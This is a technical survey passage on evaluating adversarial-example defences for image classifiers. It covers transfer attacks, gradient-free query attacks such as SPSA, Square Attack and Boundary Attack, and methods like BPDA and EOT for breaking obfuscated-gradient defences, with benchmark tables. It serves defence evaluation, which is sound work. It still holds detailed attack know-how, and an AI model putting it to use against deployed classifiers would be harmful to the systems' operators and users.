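Borji reports that the substitute attack could not break the robust models. On Tiny ImageNet it lowered accuracy by about 5 points, while the direct attack lowered it by more than 25, so it missed most of the errors that the direct attack found. The substitutes may have learned too little, or their examples may have transferred badly for another reason. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by reporting how often the substitute agrees with the target and by running the same attack on an undefended network.

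### Copying the defence or using another model

Many papers use "transfer attack" for any attack computed on one model and tried on another, but the labels used to train the first model matter. If a defended network mistakes a certain cat for a dog, a substitute trained on that network's predictions learns to call the cat a dog, whereas a model trained independently on the original dataset learns the correct label. The substitute can therefore learn peculiarities of the defence that are absent from the independent model's training data.

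*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) calls the attack "adaptive" when the attacker trains the substitute on labels from the defended model, and "pure" when the attacker uses the original labels. The pure attack produces the same examples regardless of the defence, so it shows only whether a defence withstands perturbations made for ordinary networks. The paper tests both attacks on nine defences published from 2018 onwards, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

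They also gave the adaptive attacker between 1% and 100% of the defence's original training images. This sensibly avoids the problem in Ding and colleagues' test, because the attacker no longer has to build a training set from a few seeds. Better synthetic points may also help. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) reports that substitutes follow the target's boundaries more closely when images are blended with the help of a robust model than when they are simply interpolated.

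The same paper objects that popular transfer tests break the black-box assumption by giving the attacker prior knowledge that a real attacker would lack. It examines the effects of the training data and the number of classes in particular. The objection matters when estimating the danger to a deployed system. When testing a defence, however, it is better to give the attacker this extra knowledge, because an attack that fails despite it is better evidence for the defence.

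### Making iterative examples transfer

BIM almost always beats FGSM on the model whose gradients it uses, but its examples used to transfer worse to other models, as Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet in 2016. The usual explanation is that BIM overfits to one model. The first gradient reflects features that many networks share, while later steps follow details of one network's loss surface that differ in other networks, so the extra progress doesn't transfer.

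In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They computed most of the examples on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and, for iterative attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. On the ResNet-50 itself, BIM had a success rate of 99.6% and FGSM 49.2%. On the other twelve models and defences, BIM's average rate was 21.7% and FGSM's was 28.7%.

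Besides overfitting, perturbation size may explain part of the difference. BIM can change a pixel by the full allowed amount only if all ten steps of 1.6/255 go in the same direction, so its perturbations are smaller on average than FGSM's, and larger perturbations tend to transfer better.

Momentum was an early improvement. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attacker keeps a running total g:

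gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

The attacker then moves each pixel by α in the direction of the sign of gₜ₊₁. The division scales every gradient to the same total size, and μ sets how much of the previous running total to keep. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 0.5, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.2. BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. The running totals are 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the momentum attack moves it up four times. Small reversals, which are likely to be specific to the source model, don't change the direction of the momentum attack's steps.

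Input variation has a similar purpose. Before computing each gradient, the attacker changes the image, for example by randomly resizing it and padding it back to its original size. A perturbation that works on many versions of an image depends less on how one network responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. Other attacks average gradients over shifted, rescaled or blended copies, or over nearby points.

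| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | HGD (a denoising defence) | Adversarially trained network | Average without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 5.9% | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 17.9% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 42.0% | 41.4% | 45.6% |
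| MEF (seeks regions where the loss stays high) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 47.6% | 75.7% |
| OPS (input transformations and random perturbations) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 60.9% | 90.4% |

These success rates include images that the target would misclassify even without an attack. Such images probably account for most of the 40% for the adversarially trained network, where the first four attacks give almost the same result.

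Progress has been less steady than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks, which their inventors had compared only with weak alternatives, did worse than a 2021 attack that averages gradients over nearby points. An evaluator who picks a recent transfer attack may therefore be using a weaker one than was already available.

An attacker can also compute each step on several source models at once, so that the perturbation has to fool all of them. The benefit depends on the models and the attack. Tramèr and colleagues gained nothing in 2017 by attacking three networks together instead of one at a time. BASES, a more recent attack, combines ten ordinary networks and adjusts how much each one counts according to the target's outputs. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that BASES succeeded 81% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50, at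 a budget of only 4/255.

### Ensemble Adversarial Training

Transferred examples can also be used to train a defence. In Ensemble Adversarial Training, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights, so that the network being trained could not learn to weaken them. Half of the images in each batch were Step-LL examples, and their source switched at random between the network being trained and the fixed networks.

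They tested the trained models with single-step and iterative attacks transferred from three networks that were not used in the training. The last column gives the highest error rate any of these attacks caused at ε = 16/256.

| Network and training | Clean error | Step-LL on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own Step-LL examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
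| Inception v3, with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own Step-LL examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The method cut the worst black-box error on Inception v3 from 40.8% to 33.4%, about 9 percentage points above its clean error. It did not protect against attackers who had the model's weights. Iterative attacks and Step-LL with a random start caused about as many errors as they did on the network trained only on its own adversarial examples.

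The Inception ResNet v2 version won the first round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, with 95.3% accuracy averaged over the submitted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, and most of the final entries built on it. The finals also showed that a defence with a high average can still fail against a particular attack. The winning defence, which removed noise from images before classifying them, also averaged 95.3%, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly altered the image before passing it to the published network.

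Tramèr and colleagues also argued theoretically that if a network resists the attacks used in training, its error under a future black-box attack is bounded, provided the new attack is not much stronger on average. That condition seemed reasonable in 2017, because the most damaging transferred attacks in their tests were versions of FGSM. Later attacks do not meet it. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the average success rate on unseen models rises from 28.7% with FGSM to 75.7% with MEF and 90.4% with OPS. FGSM examples fooled HGD, a denoiser of that period developed by the team that won the competition, 8.8% of the time, while OPS examples fooled it 98.1% of the time.

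### Transfer against current robust models

Stronger adversarial training has resisted these attacks much better. Djilani and colleagues attacked models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, on 5,000 ImageNet images with perturbations of up to 4/255. LGV, a strong transfer attack that samples many variants of one source network, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 about 90% of the time and an adversarially trained one less than 3%. Against the top-ranked model, a large transformer (Swin-L), attacks transferred from ordinary networks succeeded about 1% of the time or less.

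These rates make the models look much more robust than they are. AutoAttack, which uses the target's own weights, succeeded on 26% of images against Swin-L and 44% against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Attacks transferred from ordinary networks therefore missed at least nine out of ten known errors.

Attack success against robust targets was low partly because of the choice of source model. When Djilani and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on adversarially trained networks, success rose by about 6.5 percentage points on average. For one attack on Swin-L it rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, and for BASES from 1.3% to 12.6%. The gradients of robust networks resemble one another more than they resemble those of ordinary networks, even across very different architectures. Against an undefended ResNet-50, however, success was 35 points lower on average with robust sources.

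In a study of 36 convolutional networks and transformers, *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reached a different conclusion. It found that examples made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on standard ones, and it argues that evaluations should also measure how useful a robust model would be to an attacker. The degree of robustness may explain some of the disagreement. Djilani and colleagues used extremely robust sources and describe their results as complementary to earlier work on mildly robust ones. Until this is settled, an evaluator should try both ordinary and robust sources and combine the results image by image.

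Transfer attacks can also change the ranking of defences. The model ranked second on RobustBench combines a robust network with an ordinary one to improve accuracy on clean images. It did almost as well as Swin-L under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older adversarially trained networks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary network shares weaknesses with the ordinary networks that attackers use as sources.

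It is also unclear whether transfer attacks have reached their limit against adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues did not test OPS, the strongest attack in the 2026 benchmark. In that benchmark, OPS raised the error rate of an adversarially trained network from about 40% to 60.9%, although with a budget four times as large as the one Djilani and colleagues used.

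## Attacks that query the defence directly

Surviving a substitute-model attack shows only that examples made on one particular substitute transferred badly to the defended model. An attacker who can query the defended model doesn't need transfer, because they can use its outputs to check whether each change to an image brings it closer to being misclassified. Papernot and colleagues' attacker also had this access, but used it to label the substitute's training data. Score-based attacks use the model's probabilities or logits, and label-only attacks use just the predicted class.

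### Measuring the gradient pixel by pixel

An attacker without the weights cannot compute the gradient but can measure it. The attacker raises one pixel by a small amount h and queries the model, then lowers the same pixel by h and queries again. If eᵢ is an image with 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere, the slope for that pixel is

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ, y) − L(x − h·eᵢ, y)) / (2h)

This finite-difference method takes two queries per pixel, so one gradient for a 784-pixel MNIST image takes 1,568 queries. FGSM needs one gradient, while 20 steps of BIM need 20, or 31,360 queries. The attacker must repeat these queries for every image, whereas the attack on MetaMind's network using hand-drawn digits took 6,400 queries to train a substitute that worked for all 10,000 test images.

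Attacking a colour photograph takes far more queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that measuring a single gradient for Inception v3 takes 536,406 queries. Their attack, named after zeroth-order optimisation (optimisation that uses only a function's values), therefore measures the slope for only a small batch of pixels at a time. It changes those pixels before moving on to another batch, and favours pixels that matter more.

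### Random directions: SPSA and NES

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) and NES (natural evolution strategies) shift all the pixels at once. The attacker draws a random direction v, queries the model at x + hv and x − hv, and computes

[(L(x + hv, y) − L(x − hv, y)) / (2h)] · v

The fraction is the slope of the loss along v. Multiplying it by v gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and the attacker averages the estimates from many directions. In SPSA every entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, while NES draws the entries from a normal distribution. The attacker then takes ordinary PGD steps with the estimated gradient.

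The three pixels in the FGSM example have gradient entries of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02. Along v = (1, −1, 1) the slope is 0.62, so the estimate is (0.62, −0.62, 0.62). Along v = (1, 1, −1) the slope is 0.38, which gives (0.38, 0.38, −0.38). The average is (0.5, −0.12, 0.12), so all three signs are right after four queries. Some other pairs of directions would get a sign wrong, but the errors cancel as the attacker adds directions.

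An attack can raise the loss long before its gradient estimate is accurate. If all 784 gradient entries of an MNIST image have the same size, about 60% of the estimated signs are correct after 50 directions, or 100 queries. If the loss is also linear, a step with those signs raises it by a fifth as much as FGSM does, using about a sixteenth of the queries that finite differences need.

Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA, NES and ZOO on an undefended ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. With 256 difference estimates per step, accuracy fell to 29% under SPSA, 30% under NES and 72% under ZOO. With 8,192 estimates per step, it fell to 0% under SPSA and NES and 10% under ZOO, although this version of ZOO lacked some of the method's shortcuts for large images. On CIFAR-10, SPSA cut an undefended network's accuracy below 5% with 2,048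 model evaluations, a third of the number needed to estimate one gradient pixel by pixel.

The choice between SPSA and NES matters less than whether the attacker uses a one-sided or two-sided difference. Hayes (2018), in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*, ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs at ε = 0.05, aiming at the least likely class. Both succeeded on every image, with a median of roughly 15,000 to 20,000 queries depending on the step size h. Hayes also tried a one-sided version of SPSA, which compares x + hv with x itself and so needs only one new query per direction. It succeeded on 99.89% of images with h = 0.0001 but on 9.88% with h = 0.01. The curvature of the loss adds an error to the one-sided estimate that grows with h. The two-sided version compares x + hv with x − hv, where this error is the same, so it cancels.

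### SPSA against published defences

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA where ordinary gradients were missing or useless. They allowed up to 100 steps per image, with h = 0.01 and 8,192 directions per step, for a maximum of about 1.6 million model evaluations, but many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. They tested 1,000 images per defence, except for PixelDefend, which is so slow that they tested only 100.

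| Defence | Dataset and ε (0-to-255 scale) | Accuracy under the first attack | Second attack | Accuracy under the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet, 2 | 15%, transferred PGD | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75%, transferred FGSM | SPSA | 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47%, PGD | SPSA | 51% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36%, transferred from 21 fixed versions | Gradients averaged over random draws | 1% |
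| HGD, a denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75%, transferred PGD | PGD through denoiser and classifier | 0% |

The attackers used SPSA only against the defences in the first three rows. For the last two, they could compute useful gradients once they included the whole defence in the computation.

JPEG compression rounds values, so it has no useful gradient, and the gradient vanishes over PixelDefend's long optimisation. SPSA avoids both problems because it needs only the final output. The 10% figure for PixelDefend is rough because it comes from 100 images, and the true value under this attack could plausibly lie between 5% and 17%. Uesato and colleagues also suspect that a longer search would find more errors.

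On the adversarially trained network, which is a useful control, only 0.2% of images had an error that SPSA found and PGD missed. This is normal, because an estimated gradient should be no better than the exact one. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to check for this pattern on each image as well as on average, and they treat a gradient-free attack that beats a white-box attack as strong evidence of gradient masking.

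### Square Attack: searching without a gradient

SPSA still follows a slope, so it can fail where the loss is flat or very uneven. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without slopes altogether. The attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set each of its colour channels to a shift of ε or −ε.
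3. Query the model and compute the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the square if the margin is the lowest so far, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With 10,000 queries, a square in a 224 by 224 photograph starts 50 pixels wide and ends 3 pixels wide. Squares work well against convolutional networks, whose filters each cover a small square patch, because a block of changed pixels completely fills more patches than the same number of scattered pixels. On an undefended ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the attack fooled the network on every image, and needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with scattered pixels. On a VGG-16 network the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

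Square Attack also works well against models with masked gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it at ε = 0.3 on an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a penalty on large logits. PGD left 70.6% accuracy after one run and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts, while one run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries left 2.6%. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 50 runs of Square Attack left 88.25%, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack known at the time. These results help explain why AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

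### Label-only attacks

When a model returns only a label, small changes to an image far from the boundary between two classes don't change the output, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the image closer to the boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which therefore starts with an image on the wrong side of the boundary and moves it towards the original.

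The attacker draws random pixels until the model assigns the resulting image a wrong label. Each iteration then starts with a small random move that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker makes a small move towards the original and checks the label again. The attacker undoes any move that restores the correct label. Over many iterations, the image moves along the decision boundary and looks more and more like the original.

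The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Close to a nearly straight boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It has converged when the steps towards the original image shrink to zero. Since the attack minimises the ℓ2 distance (the ordinary straight-line distance), an evaluator with an ℓ∞ budget has to check the final image against that budget or adapt the attack.

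On a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack, but it needed about 1.2 million queries per image. Brendel and colleagues also tried it on defensive distillation, a training method that pushes the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes. FGSM failed completely against the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack found perturbations about 8% longer than on an ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10, so distillation had added little robustness.

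Later attacks need fewer queries. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes Boundary Attack++, which estimates the direction of the gradient from labels near the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the original input. If only one fools the model, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't have to use queries to locate the boundary exactly.

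### Query budgets

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how the cost rises as the model reveals less. They attacked an undefended Inception v3 at ε = 0.05 with versions of NES, aiming at a randomly chosen wrong class:

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
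| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" mentions a commercial service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the paper's median attack would cost about $22 if the service returned all class probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels. An operator can make attacks more expensive by hiding the probabilities, but an evaluator who runs the model locally pays only for computing time.

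Even an undefended model can look robust if the attack is allowed too few queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019), NES was limited to 200 queries per image against undefended networks. It succeeded on only 15% to 20% of images, even though any wrong label counted as a success. An attack designed for small query budgets succeeded on 63% to 82% under the same limit. A defence's score under a query attack is therefore hard to interpret without the query budget and the same attack's result on an undefended network.

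### Random scores

Randomised models are the hardest for these attacks. If the loss varies by 0.01 from one query to the next, a two-sided difference with h = 0.01 has an error of about 0.7 in the slope, and with h = 0.0001 the error is about 70. A smaller h reduces the error from curvature but magnifies the noise. Square Attack instead compares each new margin with the lowest so far, so if that lowest value came from a lucky draw, the attack may reject real improvements from then on.

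*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes a defence that multiplies all the logits by a new random factor at each query, and compares it with defences that add noise to the input, the logits or the network's internal features. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded against a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.05. The last column shows the results when the attacker averages several answers at each step, which is the usual way to counter randomness.

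| Defence | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries, one per step | 10,000 queries, ten per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 56.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 66.2% | 69.9% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 43.1% | 42.5% |

Dashtbani and colleagues compare the first and last columns to show the effect of averaging, but these columns also differ in query budget. The attacker gained about as much by using the same 10,000 queries for ordinary steps, so most of the improvement came from the larger budget. The middle column uses a different sample of test images, which could account for differences of a few points.

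Averaging is also a poor choice against random scaling, which multiplies every logit by the same factor. An attacker who sees the scaled logits can divide the margin by the gap between the highest and lowest logits. The factor cancels, so one query gives a score with no randomness.

Random scaling never changes the predicted label. Robust accuracy depends only on labels, so this defence does not change it, however badly Square Attack performs. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not stop label-only attacks.

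*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses no randomness. It alters the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker estimates points away from the true one, while the top label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.4% to 30.7%.

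Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer. One averaged ten outputs per step, which doesn't help against a defence that always returns the same output for the same input. The other, Pendulum, reverses the direction of the search whenever it stops making progress. The two attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, respectively. Because both did worse than plain Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8%, they are weak evidence that the defence resists an attacker who knows how it works. The limit of 1,000 queries may also have been too low for Pendulum. When Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries against an older score-altering defence, Pendulum raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, and its successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average.

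## Why a defence withstands one attack and fails another

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that withstands PGD but falls to Square Attack or to examples made on a substitute is odd. The usual explanation is that PGD followed a gradient that did not lead to the network's errors. Single-step adversarial training can produce such gradients by accident, and other defences produce them by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call such gradients obfuscated. The gradient may be missing or wrong because the defence contains a step such as rounding, vary because the defence is random at test time, or vanish or explode because the defence runs a long computation.

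Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly while staying within each paper's threat model. Their main tools were BPDA, which substitutes a usable gradient for a missing one, and EOT, which averages gradients over random draws.

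| Defence | Obstacle | Attack | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Rounds the input | BPDA | 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Misleading gradient | Ignores the detector | 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable and random steps | BPDA and EOT | 0.005 (ℓ2, scaled) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | EOT | 0.031 | 0% |
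| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long computation | BPDA | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | BPDA | 0.005 (ℓ2, scaled) | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | Ordinary iterative attack | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | Ordinary iterative attack | 0.015 | 15% |

The table lists each defence on its own, although some of the papers also combined theirs with adversarial training. The rows cover three datasets and two norms, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

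### Operations without a useful gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 all become 0.5. A tiny change to a pixel of 0.52 does not change the rounded value, so the derivative of the rounding step is 0. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixel is the network's gradient at 0.5, say 3, multiplied by 0. FGSM and BIM therefore leave the pixel unchanged, and PGD and RAND+FGSM change it only through their random steps.

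A substitute-model attack can still succeed because the substitute has an ordinary gradient. Query attacks can also succeed if their test changes push enough pixels across a rounding threshold.

BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) makes the white-box attack work again when a step in the defence has no useful gradient. Software computes a network's output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. The attacker keeps the real defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces that step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the defence is f(g(x)), where f is the classifier and g is a preprocessing step that changes the image only slightly, the simplest replacement for g is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker therefore computes the gradient of f at g(x) and uses it as the gradient for x.

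In the example, the gradient becomes 3 × 1 = 3. With ε = 0.031, the attacker raises the pixel from 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The network's input therefore changes from 0.5 to 0.6, more than three times the budget, so the rounding makes the attack stronger for this pixel.

Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. BPDA's differentiable replacement belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack did not work at all on PixelDefend and was many times less effective on thermometer encoding, presumably because they were then attacking a different model. As a control, Carlini and colleagues recommend adding the non-differentiable step to an undefended network and checking that the attack still breaks it.

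Some operations have misleading gradients. One detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours are spread, because adversarial examples tended to have high values. As an attacker changes the image, other images become its nearest neighbours, so a gradient computed with the current neighbours points the wrong way. The detector's inventors tried to fool the classifier and lower this score at the same time, but never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues dropped the score from the attack and made examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

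### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy et al., 2018) aims to make networks less linear, following the linearity hypothesis of 2014. It replaces each pixel value with a row of l zeros and ones, where the kth entry is 1 if the value exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code stays the same until the pixel crosses a threshold, so ordinary gradient attacks cannot start.

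Buckman and colleagues therefore designed LS-PGA, an iterative attack for the encoded inputs, and used seven steps of it for adversarial training. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the threshold, x − k/l. (Their paper says that rounding the ramp down recovers the code, but for pixel values between 0 and 1 it has to be rounding up.) The ramp has a slope of 1 for entries that are already 1 and a slope of 0 for the rest, so the gradient for a pixel is the sum of the network's gradients for the entries that are switched on. This crude approximation was enough, as these accuracies at ε = 0.031 show:

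| Network | LS-PGA | Transferred examples | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding only | 50% | not given | 0% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 67% | 30% |

The inventors' own evaluation already included a transfer attack, with examples from an adversarially trained network that lacked the encoding. Accuracy was 67% under this attack and 80% under LS-PGA. The 80% was therefore too high, because an attack without access to the defended network's weights had found errors that LS-PGA missed. But 67% was also far too high, so a transfer attack can reveal masking without showing how severe it is.

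Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47% accuracy at the same budget, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training, because the network had learned to resist LS-PGA, which was too weak to prepare it for BPDA.

Substitute models can also get around the encoding, as BPDA does. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) used four of them to make adversarial examples for a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network.

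### Randomness at test time

A random defence has a different gradient each time the attacker computes it. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 0.1, but single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. One draw then has the right sign about 63% of the time. If every pixel is like this and the loss is roughly linear, FGSM has only about a quarter of its normal effect, because 37% of the pixels move the wrong way and cancel the effect of another 37%. RAND+FGSM has the same problem and also uses part of the allowed perturbation on a random step.

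Each step of BIM uses a new random draw, so some of the noise cancels over successive steps. In this example, a pixel advances by about a quarter of α per step on average and needs almost four times as many steps to reach the edge of the budget. Unmodified BIM may therefore succeed if it runs long enough, though short runs mostly fail. Adversarial examples made on a substitute or on the undefended network do not depend on the noisy gradients. Query attacks often do badly because the randomness also disturbs their measurements.

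EOT (expectation over transformation) averages several gradients before taking the sign. If t is a random transformation, the attacker aims to raise the average loss over all draws of t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x), y)]

where E means the average over draws. With ten draws per step, the sign in the example is right 85% of the time, and with 100 draws it is almost always right.

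An attacker can break a randomised defence without covering every random version of an image. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each image at random and padded it with zeros, which gives 12,528 possible versions. They called an attack on all of them "computationally impossible" and tested one that covered 21 fixed versions. Athalye and colleagues drew fresh versions at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it in all ten trials. They also argue that limits on an attacker's computing time matter little, since a defence that takes ten times longer to attack is no more robust.

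The same remedy also works when combined with BPDA. One of the input transformations in the ICLR study rebuilds an image from small patches of clean images, making random choices along the way. Its inventors considered it "particularly crucial" that attackers could not know those choices. Their strongest versions kept more than 60% accuracy, but the combined attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

Carlini and colleagues suggest testing the attack by fixing the defence's randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it, and the evaluator should look for that fault. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate begins to fall.

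### Activation pruning

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that switches off random units in each layer of a trained network. The defence draws units r times, with probabilities p proportional to the size of their outputs, and sets any unit it never draws to zero. It divides the output of each unit it keeps by that unit's chance of being kept, 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, so that the average output stays the same. With 100 draws, the defence keeps a unit with p = 0.01 63% of the time and multiplies its output by about 1.6 when it does. It keeps a unit with p = 0.00001 only 0.1% of the time, but then multiplies its output by about 1,000.

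Athalye and colleagues criticised the original evaluation for taking only a single gradient step. The March 2018 version of the paper is more thorough than that. Its FGSM attack averages 100 draws, and it adds an iterative attack with ten draws per step. The budgets below are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and the figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the iterative attack:

| Budget | Undefended network, attacked directly | Pruned network, attacked directly | Pruned network, examples from the undefended one |
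|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At a perturbation budget of 4, adversarial examples made without any knowledge of the pruning did far more damage than those made by attacking the pruned network, which is a good reason to distrust the 76.7% figure. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this difference and explained that iterative attacks on the pruned network are noisier and need more computation.

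Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten draws per step, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015, roughly the same budget, and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Averaging therefore cannot explain the whole difference. Dhillon and colleagues took steps of 1, so at a budget of 4 they took only four steps, which left no extra steps to correct mistakes. Athalye and colleagues generally ran at least 100 steps. They also had to fix gradients that exploded because of division by numbers close to 0, most likely the tiny survival probabilities.

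Dhillon and colleagues also tried ordinary dropout and random noise in the weights and activations, and found that none of them helped when those networks were also attacked with averaged gradients. They left open why activation pruning did help. The instability may also explain this, since pruning's scaling step damaged the gradients as well as making them random.

### Long computations

Some defences clean an image by running a network many times, feeding each result into the next run. To attack the whole defence, an attacker has to compute the gradient through every run, and the chain rule multiplies the factors from each run together. Over 1,000 runs, factors of 0.9 multiply to about 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit floating point. Factors of 1.1 multiply to about 10⁴¹, which is too large for that format.

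FGSM, RAND+FGSM and BIM use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone does not weaken them. They fail when the gradient becomes exactly 0 or when rounding errors determine its sign. Query attacks and substitute-model attacks can still work in these cases because they do not backpropagate through the defended model.

PixelDefend cleans an input by searching nearby for an image to which its generative model assigns a higher probability. Its inventors dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA, which can treat the entire cleaning process as the identity function, reduced accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues found with SPSA. Two such different attacks would be unlikely to give such similar results if either were failing badly. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra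 robustness.

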